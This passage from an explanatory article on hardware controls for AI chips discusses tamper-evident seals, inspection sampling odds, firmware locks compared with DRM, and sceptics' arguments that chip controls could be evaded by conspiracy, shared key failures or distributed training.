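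Such seals do not have to be perfect. Experts have defeated some seals used in the Cold War, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. They would also add cameras, random visits, a register of chips, and a log of every period when a chip was switched off, which the chip's owner would have to explain.

Inspection is also more likely to detect large violations than small ones. Suppose tampering always leaves traces. If an owner has altered 1,000 chips out of 10,000, inspectors who examine 50 at random have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has altered only eight, inspectors who examine 300 have about a 22% chance of finding one.

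People can also conspire to deceive inspectors. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. A government could involve hundreds of people in a similar deception and punish anyone who talked.

Tamper evidence suits an agreement between states that admit each other's inspectors. It does little about smuggled chips, because smugglers will not let inspectors examine them. Only a lock that stops those chips from working would restrict their use.

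### The comparison with DRM

Smith and Cutress called Nvidia's mining limiter DRM, and the label suits most of these designs too. In each case, the buyer has full physical control of a device that someone else built to resist them. Sceptics can point out that people eventually broke most of the well-known locks of this kind, and that AI companies and states have far more money than gamers to spend on breaking them.

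Petrie, one of the designers, argues that a licence avoids the difficult task of recognising workloads. That removes one of the four causes of failure, but Nvidia's mining limiter first failed because of a vendor's mistake, and a firmware licence could fail the same way.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that its design reverses an attacker's usual advantage of needing to succeed only once. With thousands of separate locks, an attacker has to succeed repeatedly on every chip. The argument works well for physical attacks, but it is much weaker for a stolen key or an error that all the locks share, because either would still open them all together.

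The third reply is to lower the goal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect firmware locks to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and want them to supplement export controls rather than replace them. By that standard, a lock could succeed even after somebody broke it, as long as most smuggled chips remained unusable. The same lock would fail to enforce a ban on fine-tuning, because a single server of eight chips is enough to fine-tune a model.

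Other sceptics doubt that controlling chips will work, however strong the locks are. Ansari describes Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would mean controlling computing in general. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Aarne and Petrie answer that training the most powerful models of the day across many home computers will probably never be practical. If they are wrong, developers could get around the restrictions by using chips without them.
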